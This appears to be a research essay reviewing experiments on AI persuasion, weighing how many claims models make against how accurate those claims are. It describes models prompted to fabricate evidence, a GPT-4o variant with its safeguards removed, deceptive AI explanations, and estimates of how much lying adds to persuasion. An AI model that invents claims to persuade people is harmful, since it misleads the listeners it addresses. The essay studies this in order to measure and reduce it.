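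Across 13 human and AI conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well (R² = 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Hackenburg and colleagues put the number of claims on a logarithmic scale, so going from 5 claims to 10 adds as much persuasion as going from 20 to 40. The speed limits fit this pattern of diminishing returns. At 0.30 points per claim, losing 25 claims should have lowered persuasion by 7.5 points, but it fell by only 4.2. If the whole drop came from the missing claims, each doubling of the number of claims added about 2.6 points.

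Diminishing returns would make the tradeoff milder, because the last few claims, which are the least likely to be true in the simple model above, would also add the least persuasion. At 2.6 points per doubling, cutting the number of claims from 37 to 30 would reduce persuasion by only about 0.8 points.

It is still uncertain why the number of claims matters. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations, but their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little persuasion. More claims may make it likelier that listeners hear the argument they are most open to. Or people may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If listeners only need to hear the right argument, a model that found it sooner could make fewer claims and be just as persuasive. But if people respond to the number of claims itself, invented claims, which a model can produce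 without limit, could work as well as true ones.

### Two results that don't fit so easily

The coaching is an apparent counterexample. Between the two experiments, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at points in their earlier conversations. Afterwards, they made 54% more claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 points, which was not statistically significant (interval −0.5 to 2.5).

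The 54% increase is only about 1.6 claims, from roughly 3.0 to 4.6. At 0.30 points per claim, we should expect a gain of half a point, and at 2.6 points per doubling, a gain of 1.6 points. The interval includes both gains and zero, so the coaching result is very weak evidence either way.

The totals fit the theory less well. The coached debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation but were as persuasive as the slowed-down AI, which made about 12. The debaters must have persuaded people more with each claim or in some other way. This may be a fairly small exception, because across all conditions, Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear difference between human and AI persuaders after adjusting for the number of claims.

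The conspiracy experiments are stronger counter-evidence. Costello and colleagues told one version of their AI to keep its replies as short as possible while still being persuasive. It wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made 17.7 claims instead of 26.2, yet belief fell by 13.8 points, slightly more than with the full-length version. After adjusting for starting beliefs, the short version's advantage was 2.7 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 6.9.

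Costello and colleagues warn that their comparisons could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points. The interval still excludes the loss of about 2.6 points that should have followed from making 8.5 fewer claims at 0.30 points each. If the effect instead grows by 2.6 points with each doubling of the number of claims, the expected loss is about 1.5 points, which is right at the edge of the interval.

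So the UK figure probably doesn't apply to conspiracy theories, at least in this range. People who believe in one often have particular reasons, and a few well-chosen facts may be enough to answer them. Costello and colleagues also found that a single message written for the individual had an estimated 79% of the effect of a whole conversation. The number of claims may matter more in a policy debate, where any of a dozen considerations might persuade a listener.

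### Do models actually run out?

The evidence so far mostly concerns the link between claims and persuasion. The closest test of whether accuracy falls because a model runs out of facts comes from outside persuasion. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to write biographies of 183 people at different lengths. In biographies of about 100 words, 94.5% of the facts were correct, compared with 90.5% at about 500 words.

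They tested three explanations for the decline:

a) Early mistakes might lead to later ones. Zhao and colleagues planted an error in the first sentence, but the rest of the biography was no less accurate than usual (91.2% against 90.8%).

b) The model might lose track as the text grows. They put between 100 and 400 words about the person's early life before a section of fixed length about the person's career. The accuracy of the career section hardly changed, going from 92.5% to 92.3%.

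c) The model might run out of facts it knows well. They compared 400 words about one part of a person's life with 200 words about each of two parts. Splitting the text between two topics raised accuracy by 2.3 to 2.9 points, even though the total length was the same.

This is good evidence that models run out of true facts, but the effect was small. If the number of facts grows in proportion to length, the text after the first 100 words was still about 89.5% accurate, whereas only about half of GPT-4o's additional claims in the UK experiments were true. The experiments used different versions of GPT-4o and counted facts differently, which may explain some of the difference. A biography can also include any true fact about a person, while a persuader needs facts that favour its side and so could run out much sooner. The information prompt may also have reduced accuracy in some other way.

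### Predictions that could separate the two explanations

Running out of true claims and Goodhart's law can operate together. Training a model to change beliefs may teach it to make more claims, and it may then become less accurate because it runs out of true ones. But if running out is the main cause, accuracy should fall more on issues with little evidence, and less for models that know more or can search the web. Goodhart's law alone gives no particular reason to expect either.

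If models become less accurate because they run out of accurate claims, a change that makes a model more persuasive without adding claims should leave its accuracy alone. The reward model in the UK experiments is a rough test of this. GPT-4o's accuracy fell 16 points as it made 15 more claims, or about 1.1 points per claim. At that rate, the 1.15 claims that the reward model added should have lowered the Llama models' accuracy by about 1.2 points, but it fell by 2.22. The reward model may have caused the rest of the fall by selecting less accurate replies, or the Llama models may run out of accurate claims faster than GPT-4o.

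The evidence on knowledge is mixed. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models the same post-training, the larger ones were more accurate, as we would expect if they knew more. But GPT-4.5 made inaccurate claims more often than the much older GPT-3.5, which a later section discusses. Models that know more may also make more claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports 2.01 claims per message from a newer model, compared with 0.70 across the UK experiments, using the same persuasion prompt and some of the same issues. The comparison was not controlled, but if newer models generally make nearly three times as many claims, they could run out of facts they know just as quickly, even if they know more.

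The nearest evidence for the prediction about issues comes from the election experiments. Waldron reports that chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning candidates in all three countries, and that politically balanced groups of ordinary people confirmed the finding. In a commentary that Nature Asia (2025) quotes, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai attribute uneven inaccuracies to "imbalances in what the models 'know'". If the models had fewer reliable facts in favour of one side, they would run out sooner when arguing for it.

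Rand's explanation is somewhat different. He told AFP, in a report published by the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard, that the models probably mirror their training data, because right-leaning content on the internet tends to be less accurate. A model that imitates inaccurate sources could make false claims well before it runs out of true ones. Comparing the candidates' chatbots claim by claim could test the two explanations. The gap in accuracy should be there from the first claims if the models imitate their sources, but should start small and widen later if they run out of true claims.

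The UK conversations would allow a broader test, since they covered 707 issues. Researchers could rate how much good evidence exists for each position and check whether the information prompt reduced accuracy most where such evidence was scarcest.

The answer would affect how much persuasion a model loses by being more accurate. For GPT-4o, going back from 25 claims to 10 would restore 78% accuracy but reduce persuasion by 3.4 to 4.5 points, depending on whether each additional claim persuades less than the last. Leaving out only the 9.5 false claims would reduce it by 1.8 to 2.9 points, if false claims persuade as well as true ones and the model can tell which claims are false. Replacing them with equally persuasive true claims would not reduce persuasion, but this is possible only on issues where enough such claims exist.

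## Whether false claims themselves persuade

A false claim can make a model more persuasive either by moving the listener further than a true claim would have, or simply by adding one more claim. Under Goodhart's law, training favours false claims over true ones only if they move listeners further. But if a model runs out of true claims, training can favour false ones as long as they are more persuasive than no claim at all.

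If one more false claim adds more persuasive effect than one more true claim, a model can persuade more by replacing true claims with false ones. If a false claim adds some effect, but no more than a true one, false claims help only when the model lacks true ones. If a false claim adds nothing or reduces the effect, the model could leave out its false claims and be at least as persuasive.

Listeners can't tell whether a claim is true just by hearing it, so f and t can differ only for indirect reasons. An invented figure can be more striking than the real one, which raises f, but a listener who knows the subject may notice it is wrong, which lowers f.

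### Telling a model to fabricate

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether false claims themselves persuade in the second of their three UK studies. They gave the open model Llama-3.1-405B the information prompt and, for some participants, also explicitly instructed it to use fabricated information. The share of accurate claims was 2.51 points lower with that instruction (p = .006). The persuasive effect was also 0.73 points lower, but a difference at least this large would occur about 16% of the time if the instruction had no effect (p = .157). The researchers count this as some evidence that inaccurate claims are a by-product of persuasion and not its cause.

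A p-value of .157 puts the estimate 1.415 standard errors from zero. The standard error is therefore 0.73 / 1.415 = 0.516 points, and the 95% interval is

−0.73 ± 1.96 × 0.516, or −1.74 to 0.28.

So the instruction itself probably gave the model no more than a small advantage. But it also barely changed what people heard, since roughly a quarter of the model's claims were inaccurate without it. In a conversation with n claims, a drop of 2.51 points in accuracy means that only 0.0251n claims changed from accurate to inaccurate. Dividing the ends of the interval by that number shows how much each of those claims could have mattered:

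| Claims per conversation | Extra false claims | Largest gain per swapped claim | Largest loss per swapped claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.13 | 2.2 points | 13.9 points |
| 10 | 0.25 | 1.1 points | 6.9 points |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.6 points | 3.5 points |

In the UK experiments, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion. Even at 20 claims per conversation, the result is compatible with a false claim being nearly three times as persuasive as a true one, or with it backfiring badly.

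The test had almost no chance of detecting a realistic difference. If a conversation contained ten claims and a false claim were twice as persuasive as a true one (0.60 points instead of 0.30), the instruction would have raised the persuasive effect by less than 0.08 points. Detecting that reliably would require over a million participants, and this comparison had about 3,600.

The comparison may also have slightly understated the fabricating model's relative persuasiveness. Fewer than 2,900 people took part in the branch of the study that included the fabrication instruction, so the analysis must have included others. They appear to be people who received the plain information prompt elsewhere in the study, about half of whom got replies selected by a reward model. If so, the 2.32-point gain from that selection raised the comparison group's average by about half a point, and the upper end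 of the interval should be nearer 0.8 than 0.3.

It isn't clear why such a blunt instruction had so little effect. The model may not always have followed it, or may already have been inventing most of the false claims it could make sound plausible. Some fabrications may also have been close enough to the truth for the fact-checking model to score them above 50.

### Inaccurate claims across all the conditions

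Hackenburg and colleagues also compared the conditions within each study, using a regression to estimate how the average change in opinion depended on the average number of claims and the average number of inaccurate ones. With the total held constant, one more inaccurate claim means one fewer accurate claim, so the coefficient on inaccurate claims estimates f − t. The coefficient on total claims estimates t, and adding the two coefficients gives an estimate of f.

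| Conversations compared | t | f − t (95% interval) | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, first conversation (13 models) | 1.21 | −3.45 (−4.05 to −2.86) | −2.24 |
| Study 1, second conversation (GPT-4o only) | 0.43 | −0.20 (−4.07 to 3.66) | 0.23 |
| Study 2 | 0.49 | −0.35 (−0.89 to 0.18) | 0.14 |
| Study 3 | 0.31 | −0.30 (−0.51 to −0.08) | 0.01 |

None of the estimates of f − t is positive, and two are significantly negative. Taken literally, the Study 3 figures imply that false claims add almost nothing to persuasion, so removing GPT-4o's roughly 9.5 false claims per conversation would reduce it by about 0.1 points, rather than the 1.8 to 2.9 points estimated earlier.

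The first row is a good reason not to take the figures literally, because it implies that four or five false claims would cancel the entire effect of an average conversation. A likelier explanation is that the models in that study differed in many ways besides accuracy. The smallest, Qwen1.5-0.5B, made accurate claims only about 40% of the time, compared with 85% for GPT-4o. More than 10% of the people assigned to it also dropped out before giving a final opinion, compared with about 3% for GPT-4o. A model that poor would probably persuade few people even if someone corrected all its facts. The regression compares models by their averages, so its coefficient on inaccurate claims also includes the effects of the models' other flaws.

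The same could be true of Study 3, where Grok-3 was the least accurate model and was less persuasive than the newer GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. If Grok-3's style put people off, inaccurate claims would look less persuasive than they are.

The GPT-4o conversations avoid this problem because they all used the same model. They differed only in the prompt and in whether the model had information about the participant, which gives just 16 conditions. The resulting interval, from −4.07 to 3.66, is too wide to be useful. Prompts also change more than accuracy, so comparing averages across prompts can't isolate the effect of a single false sentence.

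### Arguing for true and false answers

A cleaner approach is to randomly assign the persuader a true or false claim to argue for. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Participants answered every question and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor for up to five minutes each and could change their answers. The researchers told the AI advisors to argue for an assigned answer and allowed them to say false things.

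The table gives the share of people who adopted the advisor's answer, counting only conversations in which the advisor disagreed with them:

| Advisor and listener | Advisor was right | Advisor was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, listener unsure (last conversation, Experiment 1) | 76% | 82% |
| GPT-4.5, listener confident (first conversation, Experiments 1 and 2) | 84% | 57% |
| GPT-5, listener confident (last conversation, Experiment 4) | 78% | 63% |
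| Human, listener confident (last conversation, Experiment 4) | 65% | 33% |

When people were unsure, the model was about as persuasive whether it was right or wrong. Wrong answers had a six-point advantage, but it was not statistically significant. Measured by change in confidence, their advantage was 7.7 points, with an interval of roughly −5 to 20. When people were confident, correct answers were more persuasive, although the gap for GPT-5 fell just short of significance (p = .06).

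This fits the idea that falsehood matters only through what the listener can notice, since someone who knows little about a question can't tell a bad explanation from a good one. But true answers may have an advantage for another reason. When an advisor disagrees with a listener and is wrong, the listener was right to begin with. People who are confidently right may have better grounds for keeping their answer than the mistaken listeners a correct advisor faces.

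Experiment 3 helps separate these explanations. Some participants had a conversation with the AI, while others saw only a bare statement that a particular answer was correct. Among people who never learned the right answers, the AI persuaded them in 81% of conversations when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. The bare statements persuaded them 25% of the time when right and 32% when wrong. If the listeners' own knowledge fully explained the AI's advantage when it was right, true bare statements should also have persuaded more often than false ones. The AI seems to have had better arguments for the true answers, but trust could also have played some part, because each participant's advisor was either always right or always wrong before the last question.

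However, Jones and colleagues varied the truth of the conclusion, not of each claim. A model can defend a wrong answer about physics with five correct statements and one faulty step. The researchers also didn't fix the number of claims or the length of the messages. The results are therefore better evidence of how easily people accept false conclusions than of whether false claims are more persuasive than true ones.

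The experiments also tested whether an AI becomes less persuasive after being wrong. In Experiment 1, participants learned the correct answer after every conversation. An AI that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of people in the fifth conversation, compared with 95% for one that had always been right. In Experiment 2, nobody learned the correct answers, and the figures were 89% for the AI that had been wrong and 90% for the one that had been right. False claims may reduce a model's persuasiveness over time, but apparently only if people find out that the claims are false.

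### Do surprising claims have an advantage?

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), participants rated news headlines before and after an AI classified each one and explained its verdict. Deceptive explanations changed the ratings more than honest ones did, both for true headlines (β = 0.40) and for false ones (β = 0.29). The researchers had not preregistered this analysis. As a likely reason for the result, they cite earlier research in which people shared fake news more often than true news because it was more novel and stirred stronger emotions.

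People can share a story without believing it, and there is a simpler way to account for the difference. The study measured how far a rating moved in either direction. If someone rates a true headline at 70 on a 100-point scale of belief, an honest explanation can raise the rating by at most 30 points, but a deceptive one can lower it by up to 70. Deceptive explanations could therefore move ratings further whenever people's initial ratings were roughly right. This could produce the difference even if the deceptive explanations were no more novel or emotional than the honest ones.

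Asking a model for surprising claims could still make it both more persuasive and less accurate, even if a surprising falsehood is no more persuasive than an equally surprising truth. The information prompt in the UK experiments instructed models to focus on new information that the listener was unlikely to know. Little-known facts may well be more persuasive because the listener hasn't already taken them into account, and they are probably also the facts that a model has learned least reliably. This could also explain why fabrication accompanied larger belief shifts in Wei and colleagues' simulated listeners.

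### Why the conclusion matters

A persuader choosing what to say next compares an invented claim with the best true claim it hasn't used yet, not with the average true claim. How persuasive that remaining true claim is depends on the conclusion being argued for.

Suppose a persuader makes 12 claims and an invented claim is always worth 0.30 points. The best true claims are worth nearly 0.50 points, but their value falls with each one used. It falls by 0.01 points per claim when the conclusion has plenty of evidence behind it, by 0.03 when the conclusion is contested, and by 0.10 when it is false, until nothing useful is left. A persuader who is free to lie switches to invented claims once the next true one is worth less than 0.30:

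| Conclusion | Effect with true claims only | Effect when free to lie | Invented claims used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well supported | 5.2 points | 5.2 points | 0 |
| Contested | 3.7 points | 4.2 points | 6 |
| False | 1.0 points | 3.7 points | 10 |

The numbers are hypothetical, but they show that the value of lying can vary greatly even when an invented claim always has the same effect. This makes the UK results harder to generalise, because Hackenburg and colleagues mostly used policy questions on which both sides have a fair amount of true evidence. Even a precise finding that false claims added nothing on those questions would leave open whether they help someone argue that the Moon landings were staged. The conspiracy experiments in the next section come closer to testing that.

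When this persuader argues for a contested conclusion, half of its claims are invented, but those claims add only about half a point to its persuasive effect. A model optimised purely for persuasion could therefore become much less accurate for a small gain in persuasiveness. A developer could reverse most of that loss of accuracy while giving up only a little persuasiveness.

### An experiment that could settle it

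The most direct test would use written messages, because researchers can decide exactly which claims each one contains. These messages are persuasive enough to study. In the UK experiments, a single 200-word message had an effect of 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 points when GPT-4.5 did.

The researchers would choose some conclusions with strong evidence behind them, some contested ones and some false ones. For each conclusion they would prepare four messages of equal length:

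a) The eight most persuasive true claims that a writer can find.

b) The same message with four of the claims replaced by false ones. Each false claim matches the one it replaces in length and precision, and in how surprising people find it.

c) Only the four true claims that remain in b), with the rest of the space taken up by sentences that contain nothing to check.

d) The eight most persuasive claims that the writer can come up with, true or not.

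Each participant would read one message, chosen at random, and a control group would read about something unrelated. Comparing b) with a) measures the effect of replacing true claims with false ones that seem equally good. Comparing b) with c) measures what false claims add compared with making no claim. Comparing d) with a) measures the effect of being free to lie, including by inventing something more striking than the truth. If d) were more persuasive than a), but b) and a) were equally persuasive, the benefit of lying would come from having more claims to choose from.

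If each false claim adds 0.60 points and each true one adds 0.30, replacing four true claims with false ones would add 1.2 points. Detecting this reliably would take about 2,600 people per group, assuming opinions vary as much as they did in the fabrication test. With five groups for each of the three kinds of conclusion, the study would need about 39,000 people, roughly half the total in the UK experiments. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many.

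The false conclusions would be the hardest part, because a writer may not find eight true claims that support one, and any that exist are likely to be misleading. Long-term effects would also be difficult to study. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained a month later, and it would be useful to know whether opinions based on false claims last as long. But researchers would have to leave people misinformed for a month to find out, since telling them which claims were false would change the opinions they wanted to measure.

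## Instructing a persuasive model to be accurate

If a model can identify which of its claims are doubtful, a developer might recover most of the lost accuracy by adding a sentence to the prompt that tells the model to leave them out. The model might lose little persuasiveness where it has good true claims to use instead. On this view, the loss of accuracy comes mostly from the instructions, because researchers told the models to persuade but said nothing about truth.

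The best evidence comes from *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), the January version of the conspiracy study introduced earlier. The July version has a new title and adds a fourth experiment, for a total of 3,996 American participants.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A language model checked that their answers showed real uncertainty. The researchers kept only people who put their confidence in the theory between 25 and 75 out of 100, then randomly assigned each one to a model that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. People could send up to ten messages but typically sent four or five.

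The first study used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, and the second used the ordinary version. In both, the prompt told the model to build the most compelling case it could and explicitly allowed it to invent evidence. The version without safeguards raised belief by about 14 points when it argued for a theory and lowered belief by about 12 when it argued against one. Ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9, so OpenAI's safeguards made no clear difference to how persuasive the model was.

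The true side had one advantage that the averages don't show. In the first study, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 8% of those who heard the case for it. But participants rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger (4.11 versus 3.84 on a five-point scale), even though the claims in those arguments were less accurate. Participants evidently weren't correcting for the inaccuracy.

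Everyone who had heard the case for a theory then had a second conversation, in which an AI rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 17.7 points in the first study and 14.6 in the second, ending lower than before the first conversation. This is encouraging, but the correction came immediately and from a model that had the full transcript, and few people misled by a chatbot outside these studies would get a correction like that.

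### Adding a truth constraint

In the third study, Costello and colleagues used ordinary GPT-4o again but changed the prompt. They removed the permission to invent evidence and told the model that it "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments". They wanted it to be both accurate and persuasive.

| | Free to invent evidence (Study 2) | Told to be accurate (Study 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean claim accuracy, arguing for the theory | 67.5 | 85.6 |
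| Mean claim accuracy, arguing against it | 87.0 | 89.9 |
| Persuasion towards the theory | 11.9 points | 4.55 points |
| Persuasion against the theory | 12.9 points | 10.98 points |

When the model argued for a theory, it became much more accurate but lost over 60% of its persuasive effect. When it argued against one, its accuracy and persuasive effect changed little, and the drop in persuasion was not statistically significant.

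These accuracy scores cover only concrete claims that support the model's assigned side, typically 10 to 20 per conversation. In the January version, the researchers scored every claim and found almost no gap under the constraint (90 when arguing for the theories, 91 when arguing against them). The narrower measure seems better because a model arguing for a theory may also concede true facts to the other side, which raises its average without making its own case more accurate.

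The constraint apparently didn't work by making the model write less. GPT-4o wrote about 1,250 words per conversation in both studies, though that figure combines the two sides.

### Changing sides

Some of the lost persuasion came from the 14.8% of conversations in which, according to an automated judge, the constrained model didn't try to persuade people of the theory. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, a larger drop than when the model was supposed to argue against a theory.

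The researchers read 60 of these conversations and found that the model rarely refused outright. It often began by defending the theory but ended up arguing against it as it set out accurate facts. Jones and colleagues saw something similar without any truth constraint. Their AI advisors had trouble coherently defending some wrong answers to reasoning questions.

Among conversations in which the model did try to persuade, about 64% of the standard effect remained, or roughly 7.6 points. (The January version describes a 67% *reduction*, but its own averages imply that about 67% remained.) We can use these figures to divide up the loss. If the model had argued as effectively as before whenever it tried, the average effect would have been

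0.852 × 11.9 + 0.148 × (−14.4) = 8.0 points.

The fall from 11.9 to 8.0 is then due to the model changing sides, and the further fall to 4.55 is due to weaker arguments. So a little over half of the loss came from about one conversation in seven. This assumes the standard model always tried to persuade, which is nearly true.

A human lobbyist who must tell the truth would probably not switch sides halfway through a meeting. For that kind of persuader, the 36% loss is a better guide than the 62% loss to how much honesty reduces persuasion.

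Even the 36% is uncertain, because the conversations in which the model kept arguing for the theory are not a random sample. They may concern theories with more true evidence in their favour. Costello and colleagues tried to allow for this by estimating, for each conversation in which the model argued against a theory, whether it would have complied if told to argue for it. They then compared only the conversations in which the model had complied or probably would have. Arguing for the theory was still 3.2 points less persuasive, but the interval ran from 0.2 to 6.1.

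### Comparing two separate studies

The third study randomly assigned participants to hear the case for their theory or the case against it, so the difference between 4.55 and 10.98 points comes from a randomised comparison. The fall from 11.9 to 4.55 is weaker evidence, because participants were not randomly assigned to the free or the constrained prompt. The researchers recruited the two groups separately, and the average age was 58.9 in the second study and 48.0 in the third. Participants chose their own theories, so the younger group may also have chosen different ones, with more or less true evidence behind them.

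The people who heard the case against their theory provide a partial check. If the younger group had been harder to persuade in general, the effect should have fallen by a similar amount on both sides. It fell by 7.35 points on one side and 1.92 on the other, a difference of 5.4 points. The margin of error on that difference, calculated from the intervals in the January version, is about 4 points either way, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. But this check can't rule out that the younger group was harder to persuade in one direction only.

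Costello and colleagues did not preregister the third study separately, and they label all its results exploratory. However, they decided on the new prompt before collecting any data, and they otherwise repeated the second study's procedure.

A bigger problem is that the prompt changed in two ways at once, adding an instruction to be accurate and withdrawing the permission to invent evidence. Some of the 18-point gain in accuracy may have come from withdrawing that permission, which an ordinary persuasion prompt never gives. The effect may have been small, since explicitly telling a Llama model to fabricate in the UK experiments lowered its share of accurate claims by only 2.51 points. But that was a different model arguing about different topics. A third prompt that didn't mention truth would have shown how much each change contributed.

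The fourth study used newer models: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. Its comparison between models is stronger because each participant was randomly assigned one of the four. However, all four received the original prompts, which allowed them to invent evidence, so the study doesn't test whether a truth constraint works on them. Such a constraint would have applied to more claims, since the newer models wrote about 2,580 words and made about 48 claims per conversation, compared with about 35 claims in the first three studies.

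### True and false conclusions

These results suggest that being accurate makes a model slightly less persuasive when its conclusion is true and much less persuasive when it is false. This matches the invented example in the previous section, in which avoiding lies weakened a persuader most when it had little true evidence.

But the constraint also raised accuracy very little when the model argued against a theory, since its claims already scored 87.0. Persuasion fell by 1.92 points and accuracy rose by 2.9, a loss of 0.66 points of persuasion per point of accuracy. When the model argued for a theory, persuasion fell by 7.35 points and accuracy rose by 18.1, a loss of 0.41 per point. On these estimates, the model lost more persuasion per point of accuracy when its conclusion was true. However, the 1.92-point drop could easily be noise. Its interval runs from about −1.2 to 5.0, which is consistent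 with no loss or with the loss of more than a third of the persuasive effect.

The first study helps here. With its safeguards removed, GPT-4o was noticeably less accurate even when it argued against theories, so there was more accuracy to gain:

| Arguing against the theory (January figures) | Mean accuracy of all claims | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 79 | 12.1 points |
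| Standard model | 89 | 12.9 points |
| Standard model, told to be accurate | 91 | 11.2 points |

Accuracy rose by 12 points over the three studies, while the persuasive effect hardly changed. This comparison is also between separately recruited groups, but it is better evidence than the truth constraint alone that a model arguing for a true conclusion can be more accurate without becoming much less persuasive.

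*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a related study, suggests a plausible reason for this. It attributes the success of such conversations to the facts and evidence the AI provides, and it found no sign that people were less persuaded when they thought they were talking to an expert instead of an AI. If true facts already accounted for most of the persuasion, banning false claims would reduce it very little.

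The gap between true and false conclusions seems to come from the constraint limiting what the model could say in favour of a theory, and probably not from listeners noticing lies. Without the constraint, GPT-4o was about equally persuasive on both sides, and Jones and colleagues found an advantage for true answers only among people who were already confident. With the constraint, the model could still make some case for a theory, partly because true claims can mislead.

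Calling the theories "false" is also a simplification. Participants chose their own, and the topics included the Moon landings, the assassination of John F. Kennedy and the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which is a disputed hypothesis with some serious supporters. We can't use an average over this mixture to estimate how much persuasiveness someone would lose by being accurate while defending a plainly false claim, where the loss could be larger. We also can't use it for a policy such as free bus travel, which isn't true or false in the same way. The loss for a policy might fall somewhere between the losses for the two sides, but that is a guess.

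### Asking for good facts

The UK experiments seem at first to contradict the idea that models will be accurate if asked. Hackenburg and colleagues say their information prompt focuses on "lots of high-quality facts", yet it made several models less accurate. In one study, GPT-4.5's share of accurate claims fell from 70% to 56%.

The prompt, which *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reproduces in full, helps explain this. It instructs the model to lead with the most compelling evidence, focus on new information that the user probably hasn't heard, cite specific studies, and present everything clearly and "authoritatively". It doesn't require the claims to be true. A model could follow all of these instructions by making up a study, and some of them are easier to follow that way.

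So the information prompt is evidence that asking a model for facts isn't enough to get accurate ones. It doesn't test an explicit instruction to be accurate.

The direct test would be to add such an instruction to the information prompt and randomly assign people to one version or the other. The estimate in an earlier section was that GPT-4o would lose 1.8 to 2.9 points of persuasion if it left out all its false claims. If opinions varied as much as they did in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, detecting a 2-point loss reliably would take about 1,500 people per group, which is small by the standards of this research.

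Such an instruction might make little difference to a newer model. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra used the same information prompt with 1,500 British adults, and 95.7% of its claims scored above 50 for accuracy. More than half of the rest scored exactly 50. The model still moved people by 12.6 points when they weren't warned about its purpose. The researchers had picked issues on which the UK models were especially persuasive, and they didn't test an older model for comparison. But the study does show that the wording of the prompt doesn't force a model to be inaccurate.

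### Does the model know which claims are doubtful?

Telling a model to be accurate can only prevent errors that it can recognise, so its discrimination and calibration matter. A model has good *discrimination* if it is more confident in its true claims than in its false ones. It is well *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the claims it is 80% sure of are true.

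Leaving out doubtful claims requires discrimination, the ability to assign higher probabilities to true claims than to false ones. Without it, the model will drop true and false claims alike. Calibration, the match between those probabilities and how often the claims are true, determines whether the model leaves out too many claims or too few. If a model assigns a probability of 99% to every true claim and 95% to every false one, it discriminates perfectly, but an instruction to use only accurate claims would change nothing, because the model would treat 95% as high enough to include a claim.

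GPT-4o's rough totals under the information prompt, 15.5 true claims and 9.5 false ones per conversation, can illustrate how much discrimination matters. Suppose an accuracy instruction leads it to drop the claims it doubts without replacing them, and that true and false claims are equally persuasive. The shares of claims dropped are invented:

| False claims dropped | True claims dropped | Claims left | Share accurate | Persuasion lost |
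|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 14.9 | 94% | 1.9 to 3.0 points |
| 60% | 10% | 17.8 | 79% | 1.3 to 2.2 points |
| 40% | 40% | 15.0 | 62% | 1.9 to 3.0 points |

The lower estimates assume that each additional claim adds less than the last, and the higher ones assume that every claim adds 0.30 points. The model's persuasiveness falls by about the same amount in the first and last rows. In the first row, the model becomes almost entirely accurate, but in the last its accuracy doesn't improve because it can't distinguish its accurate claims from its inaccurate ones.

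Costello and colleagues take their result as a sign that GPT-4o's deception was at least partly deliberate, because it "knew which false claims to avoid" when they told it not to lie. That seems right, but deliberate inventions should be the easiest falsehoods for a model to avoid. GPT-4o had permission to invent evidence in the second study, and a model that has just made up a document should be able to leave it out. Honest mistakes are harder to avoid, because the model has no particular reason to doubt them.

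The scores are consistent with this. The constraint removed 56% of the gap between the model's accuracy score and a perfect 100 when the model argued for a theory, but only 22% when it argued against one, where it had presumably invented less. Some of the remaining gap may not reflect error. GPT-5.6 Terra's claims averaged 90.3 on a similar scale even though nearly all of them counted as accurate, so a score of 89.9 may be close to the practical maximum.

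The election experiments of Lin and colleagues are a warning about unintentional mistakes. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Vargiu and Nai point out that the chatbots' uneven inaccuracies appeared "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". If they are right that the models had less information in favour of some candidates, no wording of the prompt would have fixed the problem. The models may have been following the instruction as well as they could. The commentary also notes that conversations about policy were more persuasive than conversations about personality. We would expect a model to make more checkable claims when discussing policy, and so to have more chances to make such mistakes.

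Some researchers now routinely instruct models to be truthful. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, GPT-4.1 was instructed to persuade 2,144 Americans of the consensus among economists while remaining truthful. But every participant's chatbot had that instruction, as did those in the election experiments, so neither study can show how it affected persuasion or accuracy.

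Testing calibration directly would be fairly easy, because the UK experiments produced 466,769 claims with accuracy scores. Researchers could ask each model how likely its own claims are to be true, without showing it the conversation, and compare its answers with the scores. If GPT-4o gave low probabilities to most of its false claims, a plain instruction to be accurate should remove them. If it was confident in them, it would also need an outside source, such as a search engine. Training could change the result, since Wei and colleagues found that training for persuasion made models worse at recognising fabrications. A later section covers whether accuracy instructions still work after such training.

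Even a perfectly calibrated model is accurate only if whoever deploys it wants it to be. Costello and colleagues present the truth constraint as a proof of concept, not as protection against determined misuse. A campaign that writes its own prompt can leave the constraint out, and these results suggest it would have good reason to if it were arguing for something false.

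## Giving a persuasive model search and sources

Instructing a model to be accurate can't remove an error that the model is confident about. Retrieval grounding, which means giving the model documents or search results to base its claims on, might remove it, because the model can then read a figure instead of recalling it.

### From query to citation

Suppose a model is arguing for free bus travel and the listener objects that free buses would be overcrowded. A grounded model would typically produce its reply in these steps:

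a) It writes a search query, such as "bus crowding after fares abolished".

b) A search engine returns the passages that best match the query, and the software adds them to the text the model is working from.

c) The model drafts a reply using the passages.

d) It attaches a citation to each claim, pointing to the passage behind it.

e) In some systems, a separate check compares each claim with the passages, then removes or rewrites any claim they don't support.

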